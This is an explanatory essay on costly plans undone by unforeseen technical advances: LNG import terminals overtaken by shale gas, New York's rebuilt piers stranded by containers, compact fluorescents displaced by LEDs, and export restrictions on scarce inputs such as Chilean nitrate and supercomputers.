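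An import terminal warms LNG back into gas and can't run in reverse to export it, so Cheniere had to add liquefaction units at Sabine Pass. The first four cost $9 billion to $10 billion, at least nine times the usual price of an import terminal. That was still much less per unit of output than building a plant on an empty site abroad, because the terminal and its pipeline connections already existed. The first unit began service in February 2016, according to EIA. By 2015 the owners of four other import sites had also committed to building export plants. The conversions recovered part of the terminals' value, but only for owners who could raise several times the original investment.

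### The price that paid for both

The high gas prices that made import terminals look profitable also made domestic shale drilling profitable. EIA estimated in 2004 that a new import terminal became worth building when gas cost between $3.62 and $4.58 per million British thermal units. Wang and Krupnick cite a 2012 investment report that found drillers in the best part of the Barnett could earn a 10% return at about $4 per thousand cubic feet, which is almost the same threshold.

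Drilling could respond much faster than terminal construction. Mitchell had cut the time to drill a Barnett well to about 11 days by the mid-1990s, whereas Cheniere took eight years from its decision to its first terminal. The industry also learned from each round of wells how to drill the next more cheaply. Souki admitted to Gold that he had not expected prices to rise so fast between 2002 and 2005. That surge made it worthwhile for other companies to develop shale.

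Imported gas might still have been cheaper than shale gas. Oil & Gas Journal's *US LNG imports in 2008 signal unexpected role for gas markets* (2009) put the full cost of imported LNG at $3.50 to $4.50 per million British thermal units and that of shale gas at $5.40 to $7.50. But exporters sell to whoever pays most, which in 2008 was usually Europe or Japan, so the low cost of producing LNG did not guarantee Americans a low price.

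This is a case of induced innovation, but it does not fit Hicks's theory neatly. Mitchell adopted slickwater in 1997, when gas was still cheap. In July 1995 a pipeline company had bought out the contract that paid Mitchell well above the market price, and Mitchell's Barnett wells were now barely profitable. So its engineers looked for savings of any kind and cut spending on gel, nitrogen, acid and high-grade sand, which agrees with Salter's point that firms try to lower their total costs. High prices came later and funded the method's spread and its combination with horizontal drilling, which probably mattered more to the terminals than the original invention did.

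### Public research and private persistence

Government support was an earlier and clearer link between scarcity and invention. Price controls led to severe gas shortages in the 1970s, and the new Department of Energy responded by funding research into gas that was hard to extract from rock. It spent $137 million, in 1999 dollars, on its eastern shales programme between 1978 and 1992. Congress added a tax credit in 1980. By 1992 the credit was worth 94 cents per thousand cubic feet for shale gas that qualified in full, when gas sold for about $2.

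Mitchell Energy got some help from government research. In 1978 the Department of Energy helped pay for what was then the largest fracturing job ever done in dense sandstone, and Mitchell used that experience in the Barnett Shale. Government laboratories also developed microseismic mapping, which uses sensors in one well to detect the tiny tremors from fracturing in another and show where the cracks have gone. The mapping failed in the Barnett in 1995 and 1997 but worked by about 2000. Drillers later used it to keep the cracks from horizontal wells away from water-bearing rock below the shale.

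Most of the evidence suggests that the breakthrough itself came from private persistence more than government support. The government's programme did not cover the Barnett, and foam fracturing, which had worked in the eastern shales, did poorly there. The low estimate of the Barnett's gas, which probably slowed Mitchell down, came from a joint project with the Gas Research Institute, which the industry funded through a charge approved by regulators. The Barnett qualified only for a smaller tax credit, and when the credit ended for new wells in 1992, Mitchell more than doubled its drilling rate there. The slickwater method came from another private company.

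Mitchell had invested about $250 million in the Barnett by 1997 without earning it back, but it had unusual reasons to continue. It needed gas for its own processing plant, and its contract had paid about $1.25 per thousand cubic feet above the market price. Its early wells passed through shallower gas, so a well that failed in the shale was not a total loss. It could also lease land cheaply and profit when the land rose in value, as its owners eventually did when Devon bought the company.

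Wang and Krupnick do not try to measure how much each cause contributed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without that cause. Public research seems to have mattered most before Mitchell started, by showing that shale could yield gas at all, and again after 2000, when mapping made horizontal wells more reliable. In the years between, progress depended on one company, Mitchell, continuing to spend.

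### How well the case passes the tests

The terminals and the TXU buyout were committed plans that depended on gas staying expensive. The terminal plan's critical assumption is unusually easy to identify because the EIA published the price at which a terminal would be profitable.

Shale did falsify the assumption, but the terminals had other problems first. Oil & Gas Journal listed several causes of the empty docks in 2008. Exporting countries had built liquefaction plants more slowly than importers had built terminals, an outage at Japanese nuclear plants had drawn cargoes to Japan, and the recession had cut industrial demand. American import terminals had also failed before, without a shale boom. Companies built four between 1971 and 1981, and owners soon closed three of them after the government loosened its control of gas prices and domestic gas became cheaper. Most of the 70 or more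 proposals of 2005 would have failed even without shale, since there was room for ten at most.

The terminals that were built would probably have recovered without shale. If domestic output had grown as slowly as EIA expected, American buyers would have had to outbid Europe and Japan for gas, and ships would have brought it to the terminals. Shale turned what might have been a few bad years into a permanent loss of the import business. It is less clear whether TXU would have survived without shale, because a company with that much debt might have failed in the recession anyway.

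There is good evidence that shale gas drew little attention up to 2005. Greenspan praised the technology that was opening up tight sands and coalbeds but did not mention shale. EIA's 2002 forecast mentioned shale only in a list of examples, and it projected that much of the growth in unconventional gas would come from the Rocky Mountains. Abraham was promoting imports while heading the department that had paid for 14 years of shale research. Mitchell avoided publicity while it was leasing land, but journals and government reports described the techniques, and anyone could look up the Texas well records. Shale gas is a much stronger example of a quiet advance than the fibre networks, whose builders knew about multiplexing.

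The test is harder to apply to TXU. By the end of 2007 the Barnett had more than 9,000 producing wells, a short drive from the company's head office in Dallas. But most people were watching the price of gas, which was still rising. In April 2008 Davis and Gold (2008), in *Surge in Natural-Gas Price Stoked by New Global Trade*, warned Wall Street Journal readers of a likely fuel shock from natural gas. Ten months later Gold was reporting on the idle import terminals.

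## How did the shipping container strand rebuilt city piers?

New York's rebuilt piers emptied because shipping containers could travel from the factory to the customer without being opened, so shippers no longer needed a berth near the city's warehouses.

### 194,582 pieces of cargo

In 1954 the US National Academy of Sciences studied one voyage of an ordinary cargo ship, the Warrior, from New York to Germany. The economist Marc Levinson uses the study in *The Box* (2006), his history of the container, to show what loading a ship involved. The Warrior carried 5,015 tons in 194,582 pieces, averaging about 25 kilograms each. The pieces included 74,908 cases, 24,036 bags, 815 barrels and 53 wheeled vehicles, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *World shipping container capacity has grown six-fold since 2000*.

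Dockers handled each piece of cargo several times. They unloaded it at the pier, stored it until the ship came in, then stacked it with other pieces on a pallet, which a winch lifted into the hold. A second gang in the hold unloaded the pallet and packed every piece by hand, because loose cargo could shift in a storm and endanger the ship. At the destination port, dockers did all this in reverse, and they had to empty the ship before refilling it.

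*All Aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate by San Francisco's port commission that unloading alone took seven to ten days. A typical transatlantic cargo ship spent as much time in port as at sea, according to a review of Levinson's book in The New York Review of Books. In New York, handling a ton of cargo took almost 50% longer in 1956 than in 1950.

### What the box saved, and what it cost

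On its 1956 voyage the Ideal X carried 58 containers, which were truck bodies without wheels that a crane lifted aboard whole. Loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton at the time, while loading the Ideal X cost 15.8 cents a ton. These figures leave out the price of the containers and of refitting the ship, so the overall saving was smaller. In a study of about 1967, the Port of New York Authority estimated that containers could save ship operators at least $8 a ton between piers on the North Atlantic. It estimated that exporters would save another $12 a ton on average because they would no longer need special packaging.

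Ships also spent less time in port. The San Francisco commission estimated that dockers could unload and reload a container ship in 48 hours or less.

In exchange, containers needed land. A ship might drop off 500 boxes and collect another 500, so each berth needed a yard with room for 1,000, which the Authority's study put at 10 to 12 acres. Ducruet and colleagues' analysis of records from New Orleans suggests that container terminals used land about 75% more intensively than the terminals they replaced.

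A port also needed far fewer berths. The Authority's study found that a well-designed container berth could handle 500,000 tons a year, while most operators would have considered 70,000 to 110,000 tons a very good result at the most modern conventional pier. The study's forecast of 8.8 million tons of containerised foreign trade through the harbour in 1975 would fill about 18 berths. Manhattan and Brooklyn had 283 working piers in the mid-1950s. Even if the city had found enough land, most of those piers would have had no ships.

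### The rebuilding plans

The city's Department of Marine and Aviation ran the municipal piers. Its commissioner, Vincent O'Connor, said in 1955 that improving them at once was "imperative if New York is to retain its supremacy as a port". The department undertook a $200 million redevelopment, according to the Historical Marker Database's *Pier 76 Construction*. Pier 76, on the Hudson, cost $9 million. Mayor Robert Wagner held a ceremony for its first pile in August 1962, and builders finished the pier in 1964. It could take two ships and covered about five acres, mostly under a roof. Two container berths would have needed at least 20 acres of open yard.

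The Port Authority's Brooklyn programme had meanwhile grown from $85 million to $90 million. The plan was to turn 26 old piers into 11 new ones and one renovated one, finishing in 1963. In 1958 the Port Authority also paid $7.5 million for Erie Basin, another set of Brooklyn piers.

Because the Authority's facilities had to pay for themselves, it mattered how long a pier stayed useful. According to the Port of New York Authority's annual report for 1960, its marine terminals took in $13.3 million that year on a total investment of $163 million. At that rate, recovering the investment would have taken about twelve years even with no running costs. The true period may have been shorter, because some of the investment was in piers that had not opened yet. The Authority protected itself by signing tenants early, with leases of ten or fifteen years on three Brooklyn piers due to open in 1961.

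### Two bets by one agency

In 1958, the Port of New York Authority opened its first two new Brooklyn piers and began a $274 million project to complete Port Newark and build a new terminal beside it at Elizabeth, according to its annual report for that year. The 1960 report describes the Brooklyn piers and the New Jersey terminals, which it says are for "the dawning age of automated cargo handling", in a single sentence, but its figures show that the two plans were very different.

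| | Brooklyn | Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cost | $90 million | $150 million |
| Ship berths | 27 | 24 |
| Land behind the berths | 49 acres | 400 acres |
| Land per berth | 1.8 acres | 16.7 acres |

Each container berth needed 10 to 12 acres, so all the open land in the Brooklyn plan would have served only four. *Mobilizing the Metropolis* says the Authority understood when it acquired the piers that they would never have the space for large-scale container shipping. It was building Brooklyn for loose cargo and Elizabeth for containers, so it did not need to know which kind of shipping would prevail.

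The city had no land in New Jersey, so it could not make the same pair of bets. In 1948 the Authority had offered to lease, finance, rebuild and run the city's piers, but the city refused, mainly because it did not want to give up control. If the city had accepted, the Authority would probably have taken much of the later loss in Manhattan and made up for it at Elizabeth.

The city had some room on Staten Island. By about 1967 it planned a container terminal at Stapleton with nine berths on 135 acres, 80 of them landfill. That is 15 acres a berth, close to Elizabeth's figure. If the city had started there in 1956 instead of rebuilding in Manhattan, it might have kept some of the trade, although Stapleton was much further from the mainland railways than Elizabeth.

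The Authority's second bet protected the Authority but did little for Brooklyn. About four years after the Brooklyn programme was due to finish, the Authority's container study acknowledged that nobody was likely to build another conventional pier "in the near or distant future". It predicted that the new Brooklyn piers would handle whatever loose cargo was left. Red Hook WaterStories' *Atlantic Basin* calls the rebuilding of that part of the Brooklyn waterfront "promptly out-of-date". In 1980, when Piers 10 and 11 were only about twenty years old, MarineLink's *Construction To Begin On New $20-Million N.Y. Container Terminal* reported that builders were about to turn the area around them into a container terminal.

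The shipping lines' move to Elizabeth also hurt people who had no stake in the port there. In *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York*, Levinson argues that the lines' departure was a major contributor to the collapse of the city's industry between 1967 and 1975.

### Felixstowe, London and Liverpool

In Britain, trade moved to Felixstowe, a small North Sea town 90 miles from London that converted its port for containers in 1966. Sea-Land, Malcom McLean's shipping company, was an early customer and carried whisky for Scottish distillers who were tired of losing it to thieves. London had employed about 50,000 dockers in the decade after the Second World War, as many as New York. Both London and Liverpool declined, and Felixstowe eventually took 40% of Britain's container traffic, according to The New York Times' *The Container That Changed the World* (2006).

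Neither the Times nor The New York Review of Books describes a rebuilding programme in London or Liverpool like New York's, so it is unclear whether the British ports also had a plan that containers broke. They are more useful as evidence about what caused New York's port to decline. San Francisco similarly lost most of its shipping to Oakland, and Portland lost much of its trade to Seattle, though these cities did not share New York's politics or railways.

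Ducruet and colleagues tested the cause more carefully, using data on shipping and population in cities worldwide from 1950 to 1990. Container ships grew large and needed deep water, so they compared cities by the natural depth of the sea nearby. Cities with deeper water gained shipping after containers arrived but not before, which suggests the container caused the gain. Shipping also grew disproportionately in cities where land was cheap, so a crowded port in an expensive city was at a disadvantage even if it was well run.

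### Would the piers have failed anyway?

New York's piers had been in trouble long before 1956. Most of the railways ended in New Jersey and most of the piers were on the other side of the Hudson, so barges carried rail freight across. In the 1920s the new Port Authority made a film about a potato that took nine and a half hours to travel some fifteen miles from a train in New Jersey to the Bronx. Federal rules made the railways charge the same rate to either bank, which hid the cost of the crossing from shippers. These rules probably helped Manhattan less as freight moved to lorries, and Montclair State University's *What might the Port of New York look like today* points out that lorries had too little room to turn on the older piers.

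New Jersey's extra space was already an advantage for loose cargo. In 1960 the Marchessini Line tried Port Newark with one of its new ships. On the first day 99 lorry-loads left the port, and company officials said they could hope for at most 30 at their usual terminal.

Labour conflict explains less of the shift to New Jersey than it seems to, because the same dockers' union worked on both sides of the Hudson. Its rules therefore gave a shipping line little reason to move from Manhattan to Newark. Strikes, theft and rules that required extra workers did drive cargo away from the harbour as a whole, to Baltimore for example.

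The container probably sped up a decline that was already under way in Manhattan. The Authority's new piers in Brooklyn, by contrast, were wide, busy and had room for lorries. Pier 1 handled 188,455 tons in its first year and Pier 3 handled 226,423. If cargo had kept arriving loose, the Brooklyn programme would probably have paid for itself, so the container did more damage to Brooklyn's plan than to Manhattan's, even though Brooklyn's was better.

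### The promoters' mistakes

People who believed in containers also misjudged them. According to the Authority's container study, the Authority's own forecast four years earlier found little evidence that container use in foreign trade would grow faster than the slow, steady rate of previous years. The growth that followed was partly due to luck, which a port planner in 1960 could hardly have allowed for. In 1967 the US military gave McLean's company a large contract to supply its troops in Vietnam. Orszag reports that Oakland's civilian container traffic rose from 365,000 tons in 1965 to 3 million in 1969, partly because ships returning from Asia could carry exports at almost no extra cost.

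McLean made expensive mistakes of his own. In the early 1970s Sea-Land built a fleet of ships almost a thousand feet long that could cross from Newark to Rotterdam in four and a half days. They burned so much fuel that the 1973 oil crisis made them uneconomic. McLean later bought slow, economical ships just as fuel prices began to fall. Levinson told the Times that almost everybody involved with containers "at some point got the story wrong". A change in the price of oil, rather than a quiet technical advance, ruined the fast ships.

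### Applying the four tests

Both rebuilding programmes were committed to designs that gave each berth a large covered shed and very little open ground. That layout makes sense only if dockers continue to sort loose cargo at the water's edge. The container made that assumption false. It was the decisive cause in Brooklyn, while older problems also contributed in Manhattan.

It is harder to judge whether containers had low salience. In 1960 Sea-Land moved 1.06 million tons of containers through Port Newark, a third of the port's general cargo and about 5% of the whole harbour's, so everyone on the waterfront must have noticed. But all of Sea-Land's ships sailed to other American ports or to Puerto Rico. Few shipping lines planned container services on foreign routes before 1965, and the industry had no full set of international container standards until 1970.

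The new Brooklyn piers mostly served foreign trade, and their tenants included two Japanese lines and a Colombian one. The Authority therefore knew about the container but gave it little weight in foreign trade, so Brooklyn is a better example of a quiet advance than the Authority's early purchase of land at Elizabeth would suggest.

The city could have made the same mistake about foreign trade in the 1950s. It had much less excuse by August 1962, when workers drove the first pile at Pier 76, because Elizabeth's container terminal opened that year.

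## How did LEDs overtake the plan to replace bulbs with compact fluorescents?

In the 2000s governments, power companies and shops expected the incandescent bulb to be replaced by the compact fluorescent lamp (CFL), a fluorescent tube folded or coiled to fit an ordinary light socket. In 2015 about a third of American homes used mostly CFLs, but light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were becoming cheap and soon displaced them. The companies that sold CFLs could switch because they were developing LEDs at the same time, unlike New York's city government, which had rebuilt its piers only for loose cargo.

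### The plan for the CFL

An incandescent bulb heats a thin wire until it glows, and turns less than 10% of its electricity into light. A 100-watt incandescent produces about 15 lumens (the unit of light output) per watt, and a compact fluorescent (CFL) produces about 65. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lighting Industry Trends* (2014), a CFL bought in a multipack could pay for itself in less than a year.

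Many buyers still disliked the higher upfront price of CFLs, so some American power companies gave them away and others spent millions of dollars on discounts. Wal-Mart sold about 40 million CFLs in 2005, compared with 350 million incandescent bulbs. *Innovation Challenges in the Lighting Industry from 1990 to 2006* (Sanderson, Simons and colleagues, 2007) reports that Wal-Mart's chief executive had committed the company to selling 100 million CFLs a year by 2008. Chinese factories raised their output of CFLs 30-fold between 1996 and 2007.

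In December 2007 the US Congress passed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which required ordinary bulbs to use 25% to 30% less electricity for the same light. From January 2012 a new bulb as bright as the old 100-watt one could use no more than 72 watts, and limits for dimmer bulbs followed in 2013 and 2014. The law also provided for a minimum of 45 lumens per watt from 2020 if other rules did not save as much energy. McKinsey's *Lighting the way* (2012), a study of the world lighting market, listed phase-outs of incandescent bulbs in the European Union, China, Brazil and Russia. India had projects under way to replace them with compact fluorescents.

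The American law did not require anyone to buy a CFL. Halogen bulbs, a more efficient kind of incandescent, could meet the limits of 2012 to 2014, though not the minimum of 45 lumens per watt. Even so, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Savings Potential of Solid-State Lighting in General Illumination Applications* (2012) projected that, without LEDs, CFLs would supply about two-thirds of the light from new screw-in household bulbs in 2020.

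CFLs briefly reached about 30% of American bulb sales but had fallen to 15% by 2015, according to GE's *Say Goodbye, Say Hello* (2016). Customers complained that the bulbs gave harsh light, flickered, took too long to warm up and did not work with dimmers.

### White light from a blue LED

An LED is a small piece of semiconductor. When a current flows through it, electrons drop to a lower energy level and give off the lost energy as light. The material determines the size of the drop and therefore the colour. Nick Holonyak of GE made the first practical visible LED, a red one, in 1962.

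A red LED was no use for lighting a room, and nobody could make a bright blue one until Japanese researchers succeeded in the early 1990s. Blue light carries more energy than the other colours in white light, so a phosphor, a coating that absorbs light and re-emits it at lower energy, can turn some of the blue into yellow. The eye sees the mixture of blue and yellow as white.

White LEDs were at first far from replacing household bulbs. In early 2007 Sanderson and colleagues found them cost-effective only for certain uses, such as torches and screen backlights. LEDs were already three to four times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, but outside the laboratory they were still less efficient than fluorescent lamps.

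LEDs were improving at a rate that the industry knew well. Roland Haitz, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, had observed that the light from a single LED rises 20-fold every decade while the cost per unit of light falls tenfold, or about 21% a year. Copeland (2010), in *The light bulb goes digital*, explained this trend, known as Haitz's law, to Fortune readers and quoted Haitz as expecting it to last another 10 to 20 years.

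### From $40 to $3.33

The Department of Energy estimated that the average LED bulb in 2010 produced 37 lumens per watt, making it less efficient than a CFL, and cost $55 per thousand lumens. A standard 60-watt incandescent bulb gives about 800 lumens, so an LED bulb to match it would have cost about $44. By the department's figures, a typical CFL cost $3 that year.

| Date | Price of an LED bulb | Source |
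|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about $44 | calculated from Department of Energy averages |
| 2012 | $40 to $50 | GE |
| 2014 | $16 | Congressional Research Service |
| February 2016 | $3.33 | GE |

McKinsey's figures for Germany show why price mattered more than efficiency. In 2011 an LED bulb cost €35 and a CFL €9, and McKinsey assumed that the LED gave 75 lumens per watt and the CFL 65. An LED used four hours a day saved only about 65 cents' worth of electricity a year, plus about €1.30 in replacement CFLs because it lasted five times as long. At that rate a buyer needed more than 13 years to recover the extra €26. McKinsey expected the payback time to fall below two years by 2016 if prices kept dropping quickly. Its survey had found that buyers would accept two or three years, so it named 2015 as the likely turning point.

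That was about right. By early 2016 the cheapest LED bulbs cost roughly what an ordinary CFL had cost in 2010, although some multipack CFLs were cheaper.

Prices had fallen much faster than Haitz's law implied. At a tenfold fall per decade, prices would fall 2.5-fold in four years, taking a $40 bulb in 2012 to $16 in 2016. The actual price fell at least 12-fold. Bulb prices need not follow the law, which describes only the LED and not the bulb's other parts. McKinsey also pointed to a glut. Chinese companies had invested heavily in LED factories, but demand for LEDs in television screens grew more slowly than expected, so the surplus went into lighting.

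### Forecasts that came true too early

Forecasters expected LEDs to spread but mostly underestimated how quickly. McKinsey's 2011 report predicted that LEDs would take 43% of the world market for general lighting, by value, in 2016 and 64% in 2020. A year later, McKinsey raised those figures to 45% and 69%. The Department of Energy's forecast of LEDs' share in 2020, measured by the amount of light that new lamps would supply, rose from 36% in January 2012 to 48% in September 2014 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2014).

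McKinsey's forecast seems to have been close. Lacey (2017), then head of GE Lighting, wrote in *How Do I Love LED* that revenue from LED bulbs had matched revenue from traditional lighting for the first time in 2016. The American forecasts for 2020 are easier to check.

| What the forecast measured | Forecast for 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LED share of new household bulbs | 26% (Department of Energy, 2012) | 73% (third quarter of 2019) |
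| LED share of installed lighting | about 30% (Department of Energy, after 2015) | 48% |
| LED share of light sockets | more than 50% (GE, 2016) | 48% |

The 73% comes from Inside Lighting's *Lamp Indices*, which reports shipment figures from the manufacturers' association, NEMA. It is a share of bulbs, while the 26% forecast was a share of light, but that difference cannot explain a gap of 47 points. Pro Builder reported the forecast of about 30%. The 48% outcome, which covers homes and commercial buildings, comes from CleanTechnica's *U.S. DOE Publishes New Lighting Market Characterization for Baseline Year 2020* (2024).

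The Department of Energy's 2012 model underestimated how quickly LED bulbs would get cheaper and spread. It projected that an average 800-lumen LED bulb would cost about $9 in 2015 and about $3.50 in 2025, but a warehouse club was selling one for less than the 2025 price in early 2016. The model estimated each technology's market share from its price and running cost, then reduced the LED share on the assumption that buyers are slow to trust a new product. The reduction was based on how slowly electronic ballasts and thinner fluorescent tubes had spread, but LEDs spread much faster.

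CFLs fell to 3% of household bulb shipments by the third quarter of 2019 and 0.7% by early 2022, according to NEMA's *A-Line Lamp Shipments Decline in First Quarter 2022* (2022). CFLs already in homes took longer to disappear. EIA's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026) found that the share of homes using mostly CFLs fell from 32% in 2015 to 7% in 2024, while the share using mostly LEDs rose from 4% to 63%.

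### The manufacturers

On 1 February 2016 GE announced that it would stop making CFLs for the American market that year and concentrate on LEDs. Its LED rivals had made similar plans much earlier. In autumn 2009 Rudy Provoost, who ran Philips's lighting business, told analysts that LEDs, then less than 5% of that business, could be "70, 80, or 90%" of it in ten years.

Many people expected electronics companies to take over the bulb market. The analyst Philip Smallwood had predicted that Samsung, Sharp and LG would join the three dominant bulb makers, Philips, Osram and GE, but in LEDs Magazine's *The First Round Was Won by the Lighting Companies* (2014) he admitted that this had not happened. Lowe's, a large chain of hardware stores, no longer sold Samsung's bulbs, and Sharp had closed its American LED bulb operations. The old bulb makers still dominated the shelves, though the American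 LED maker Cree had joined them.

They had kept their share of a business that was becoming less valuable. An incandescent bulb lasted about 1,000 hours and cost about 50 cents. An LED bulb lasts 25,000 hours, so one sale of $3.33 replaces 25 sales totaling $12.50, and the customer does not come back for years.

Siemens, Philips and GE all left the lighting business. Siemens spun off Osram in 2013, and Osram sold its ordinary bulb business to Chinese investors in 2017. Philips floated its lighting division, now called Signify, on the stock market in 2016. GE sold its household lighting business in 2020 to Savant, a home-automation company. GE was also selling other businesses to reduce its debts, so LEDs were only part of the reason for that sale.

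### Would CFLs have won without LEDs?

CFL sales fell from 397 million in 2007 to 272 million in 2009, when LED bulbs were still far too expensive to compete. The drop suggests the plan was failing even without competition from LEDs, but the Congressional Research Service gives other possible causes: a recession, the end of some subsidies, and fewer replacement purchases because the bulbs lasted so long.

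Shipments after the legal limits took effect are better evidence. In the last quarter of 2015, halogens made up 49.7% of ordinary household bulbs shipped and CFLs 23.4%, according to LightDirectory (2016), a trade site that also published NEMA's figures. CFL shipments had dropped 56% in a year. The growth rates imply that CFLs had about 47% of shipments in late 2014 and halogens about 41%. GE's lower peak of 30% for CFLs appears to cover bulbs of every shape. So once incandescent bulbs were hard to buy, nearly half of new household bulbs were CFLs.

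In NEMA's index, LEDs gained fewer sales in 2015 than CFLs lost. But NEMA (2018) found that the index had missed many imported LED bulbs in 2016 and 2017, and it may have missed some in 2015 as well. Without LEDs, CFLs would probably have kept about half of the household market until 2020, less than the two-thirds that the Department of Energy projected. They might have gained market share after that if the government had enforced the minimum of 45 lumens per watt, which halogens could not meet.

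Fluorescent lamps might not have lasted even without LEDs, because they contain mercury. By January 2025 ten American states had acted to eliminate them for that reason, according to Electrical Contractor's *Lighting Revolution in Two Graphs* (2025), although a lamp is easier to ban when a better one is on sale.

### A well-known advance and a cheap mistake

LEDs were already attracting attention before the 2007 law, so the case fails the test of low salience. The governments that promoted CFLs were also paying to develop LEDs. The Department of Energy had supported forecasts of LED sales since 2002, according to its *Energy Savings Forecast of Solid-State Lighting in General Illumination Applications* (2019), and in 2005 Congress set up a programme to fund LED research. Sanderson and colleagues wrote ten months before the 2007 law that LEDs were "poised to revolutionize the industry".

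The other tests give mixed results. Subsidies and store promotions were commitments to the CFL, based on the assumption that it would remain the cheapest efficient bulb. LEDs made that assumption false. The American law was a commitment to efficiency. It limited the watts a bulb could use for a given amount of light, so LEDs helped to achieve its aim.

Little of the money was wasted. A CFL rated at 10,000 hours, bought in 2007 and used three hours a day, would have lasted until 2016, when its owner could replace it with an LED bulb for $3.33. It would have saved about $50 in running costs by then, though many customers complained that their CFLs failed early. American factories had little to lose because they mostly made the long fluorescent tubes used in offices and shops, although GE did spend $60 million expanding an Ohio plant, partly to make more fluorescent lamps. If the switch to LEDs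 left anyone with stranded factories, it was probably the Chinese manufacturers who made most of the world's CFLs.

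## What happened when governments relied on a scarce input to restrain rivals?

The governments that promoted compact fluorescents lost little when LEDs turned out better, because they wanted efficient light from any source. But a government that withholds an input from a rival wants that input to stay scarce, so a technique that ends the scarcity helps the rival. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips are in this position today.

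Restricting a scarce input can work for a while and still fail in the end, so a useful measure is how many years it delayed the rival in gaining a capability. The figures below are estimates, because nobody can observe when the rival would have gained the capability without the restriction.

### Chilean nitrate

Before the First World War, chemists made explosives with nitric acid, and they made most of the acid from sodium nitrate, a mineral from Chile that farmers also used as fertiliser. In 1903 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that a power able to stop exports from Chile's few harbours would leave its opponent "almost incapable of fighting" (Travis 2015, *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*).

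Ostwald's warning still looked sound ten years later. Germany used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, of which 116,000 tons came from Chile and 92,000 tons were a by-product of gas works. Only 4,000 tons came from a new process for making ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. Fritz Haber had demonstrated this process in his laboratory in July 1909, and Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, had adapted it for industrial use. BASF's plant at Oppau began production on 9 September 1913, eleven months before the war.

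On 8 December 1914 the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, and Germany received no more nitrate directly from Chile until the war ended. German officials had already begun to prepare. On 1 October the chemist Emil Fischer had advised the government to adopt the Haber-Bosch process on a large scale, and later that month Bosch guaranteed that a bigger plant could supply the army by about March or April 1915. In January the government agreed to subsidise the expansion with six million marks. BASF began making concentrated nitric acid in May 1915, five months after the battle. Until then Germany had its own stocks and more than 20,000 tons of nitrate that the Belgian army had abandoned at Antwerp.

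The Oppau plant made 20 tons of ammonia a day when it opened and about 250 by the beginning of 1917. A second plant, at Leuna in central Germany, shipped its first ammonia in April 1917, less than a year after construction began. Near the end of the war the two plants together made 650 tons a day. At that rate they would have produced about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, two-thirds more than Germany had bought from Chile in 1913.

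Much of Germany's wartime nitrogen came from an older process than Haber-Bosch, though Haber-Bosch gets most of the credit. The older process used nitrogen from the air to make calcium cyanamide, a compound that can be turned into ammonia. German factories raised cyanamide output about twentyfold during the war, to nearly 600,000 tons a year, which contained about 120,000 tons of nitrogen if the proportion was the same as in 1913. In 1918 the chemical company Hoechst, which relied largely on cyanamide, was making 375 tons of nitric acid a day, compared with BASF's 140. Even if Oppau had failed, cyanamide might have kept the army supplied.

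The blockade therefore left a gap of about five months in the nitrate supply for explosives, and stocks covered much of it. The new plants took two or three years to match the full quantity that Chile had supplied. German farms probably suffered more than the army, because Germany had imported the nitrate mainly for agriculture and the explosives factories took much of the new output.

The inventions were already in commercial use before the blockade, which led Germany to expand them. Travis judges that under normal economic conditions nitric acid from ammonia could not have replaced Chilean nitrate even in a small way. The war cut off the cheaper Chilean supply, so Germany built plants that no company would have built for profit. This is closer to Hicks's idea of induced innovation than the shale case was, because scarcity directed the effort towards one particular input.

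However, this case is a weaker example of a broken plan than its reputation suggests. The blockade covered far more than nitrate, and there is little sign that British planners were counting on a nitrate shortage. Travis repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, that a member of the War Cabinet had to ask a dinner companion what nitrate was. Ostwald held the critical assumption, but he did not plan the blockade. The advance was also public, since a British chemical journal had published an article by Haber and his assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, on the process in January 1913.

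Blocking Germany's nitrate imports took the Allies little extra effort, because they were fighting for control of the sea anyway. 1914-1918-Online's *Nitrate* (2014) concludes that shutting Germany out of the nitrate market sped up the industrial production of synthetic nitrate. The larger disadvantage for the Allies came after the war, when Germany had a nitrogen industry that they struggled to copy. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, Bosch persuaded the French at Versailles not to close the Oppau and Leuna plants, but had to let them use the ammonia patent in return.

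### Supercomputers and the moving limit

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. The American government feared that rivals would use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, and it already restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee of Western allies. Exporters needed a licence for any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

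The table gives the computer speed above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence. The figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress.

| Limit announced | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 (in force January 1996) | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
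| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers faced a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until the government dropped the distinction in 2000. The general limit rose almost a thousandfold in eight years, doubling about every ten months.

The control depended on supercomputers being special machines, which became less true during the 1990s. Ordinary processors became much faster, and engineers learned to link many of them into clusters that shared one calculation. Buyers could also add processors to some machines after delivery without the maker's knowledge. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. In one frequently repeated example, the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1996 a Russian or Chinese weapons maker could buy a machine twice as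 fast without a licence.

The Commerce and Defense departments paid for a study of where the limit should be, *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University. They considered a computer uncontrollable when tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to spend. The six factors they considered were the machine's speed, size and entry price, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many the maker sold, and whether it sold them directly or through resellers. They estimated that a model became uncontrollable about two years after going on open sale, because its first owners replaced it and the maker lost track of the old machines.

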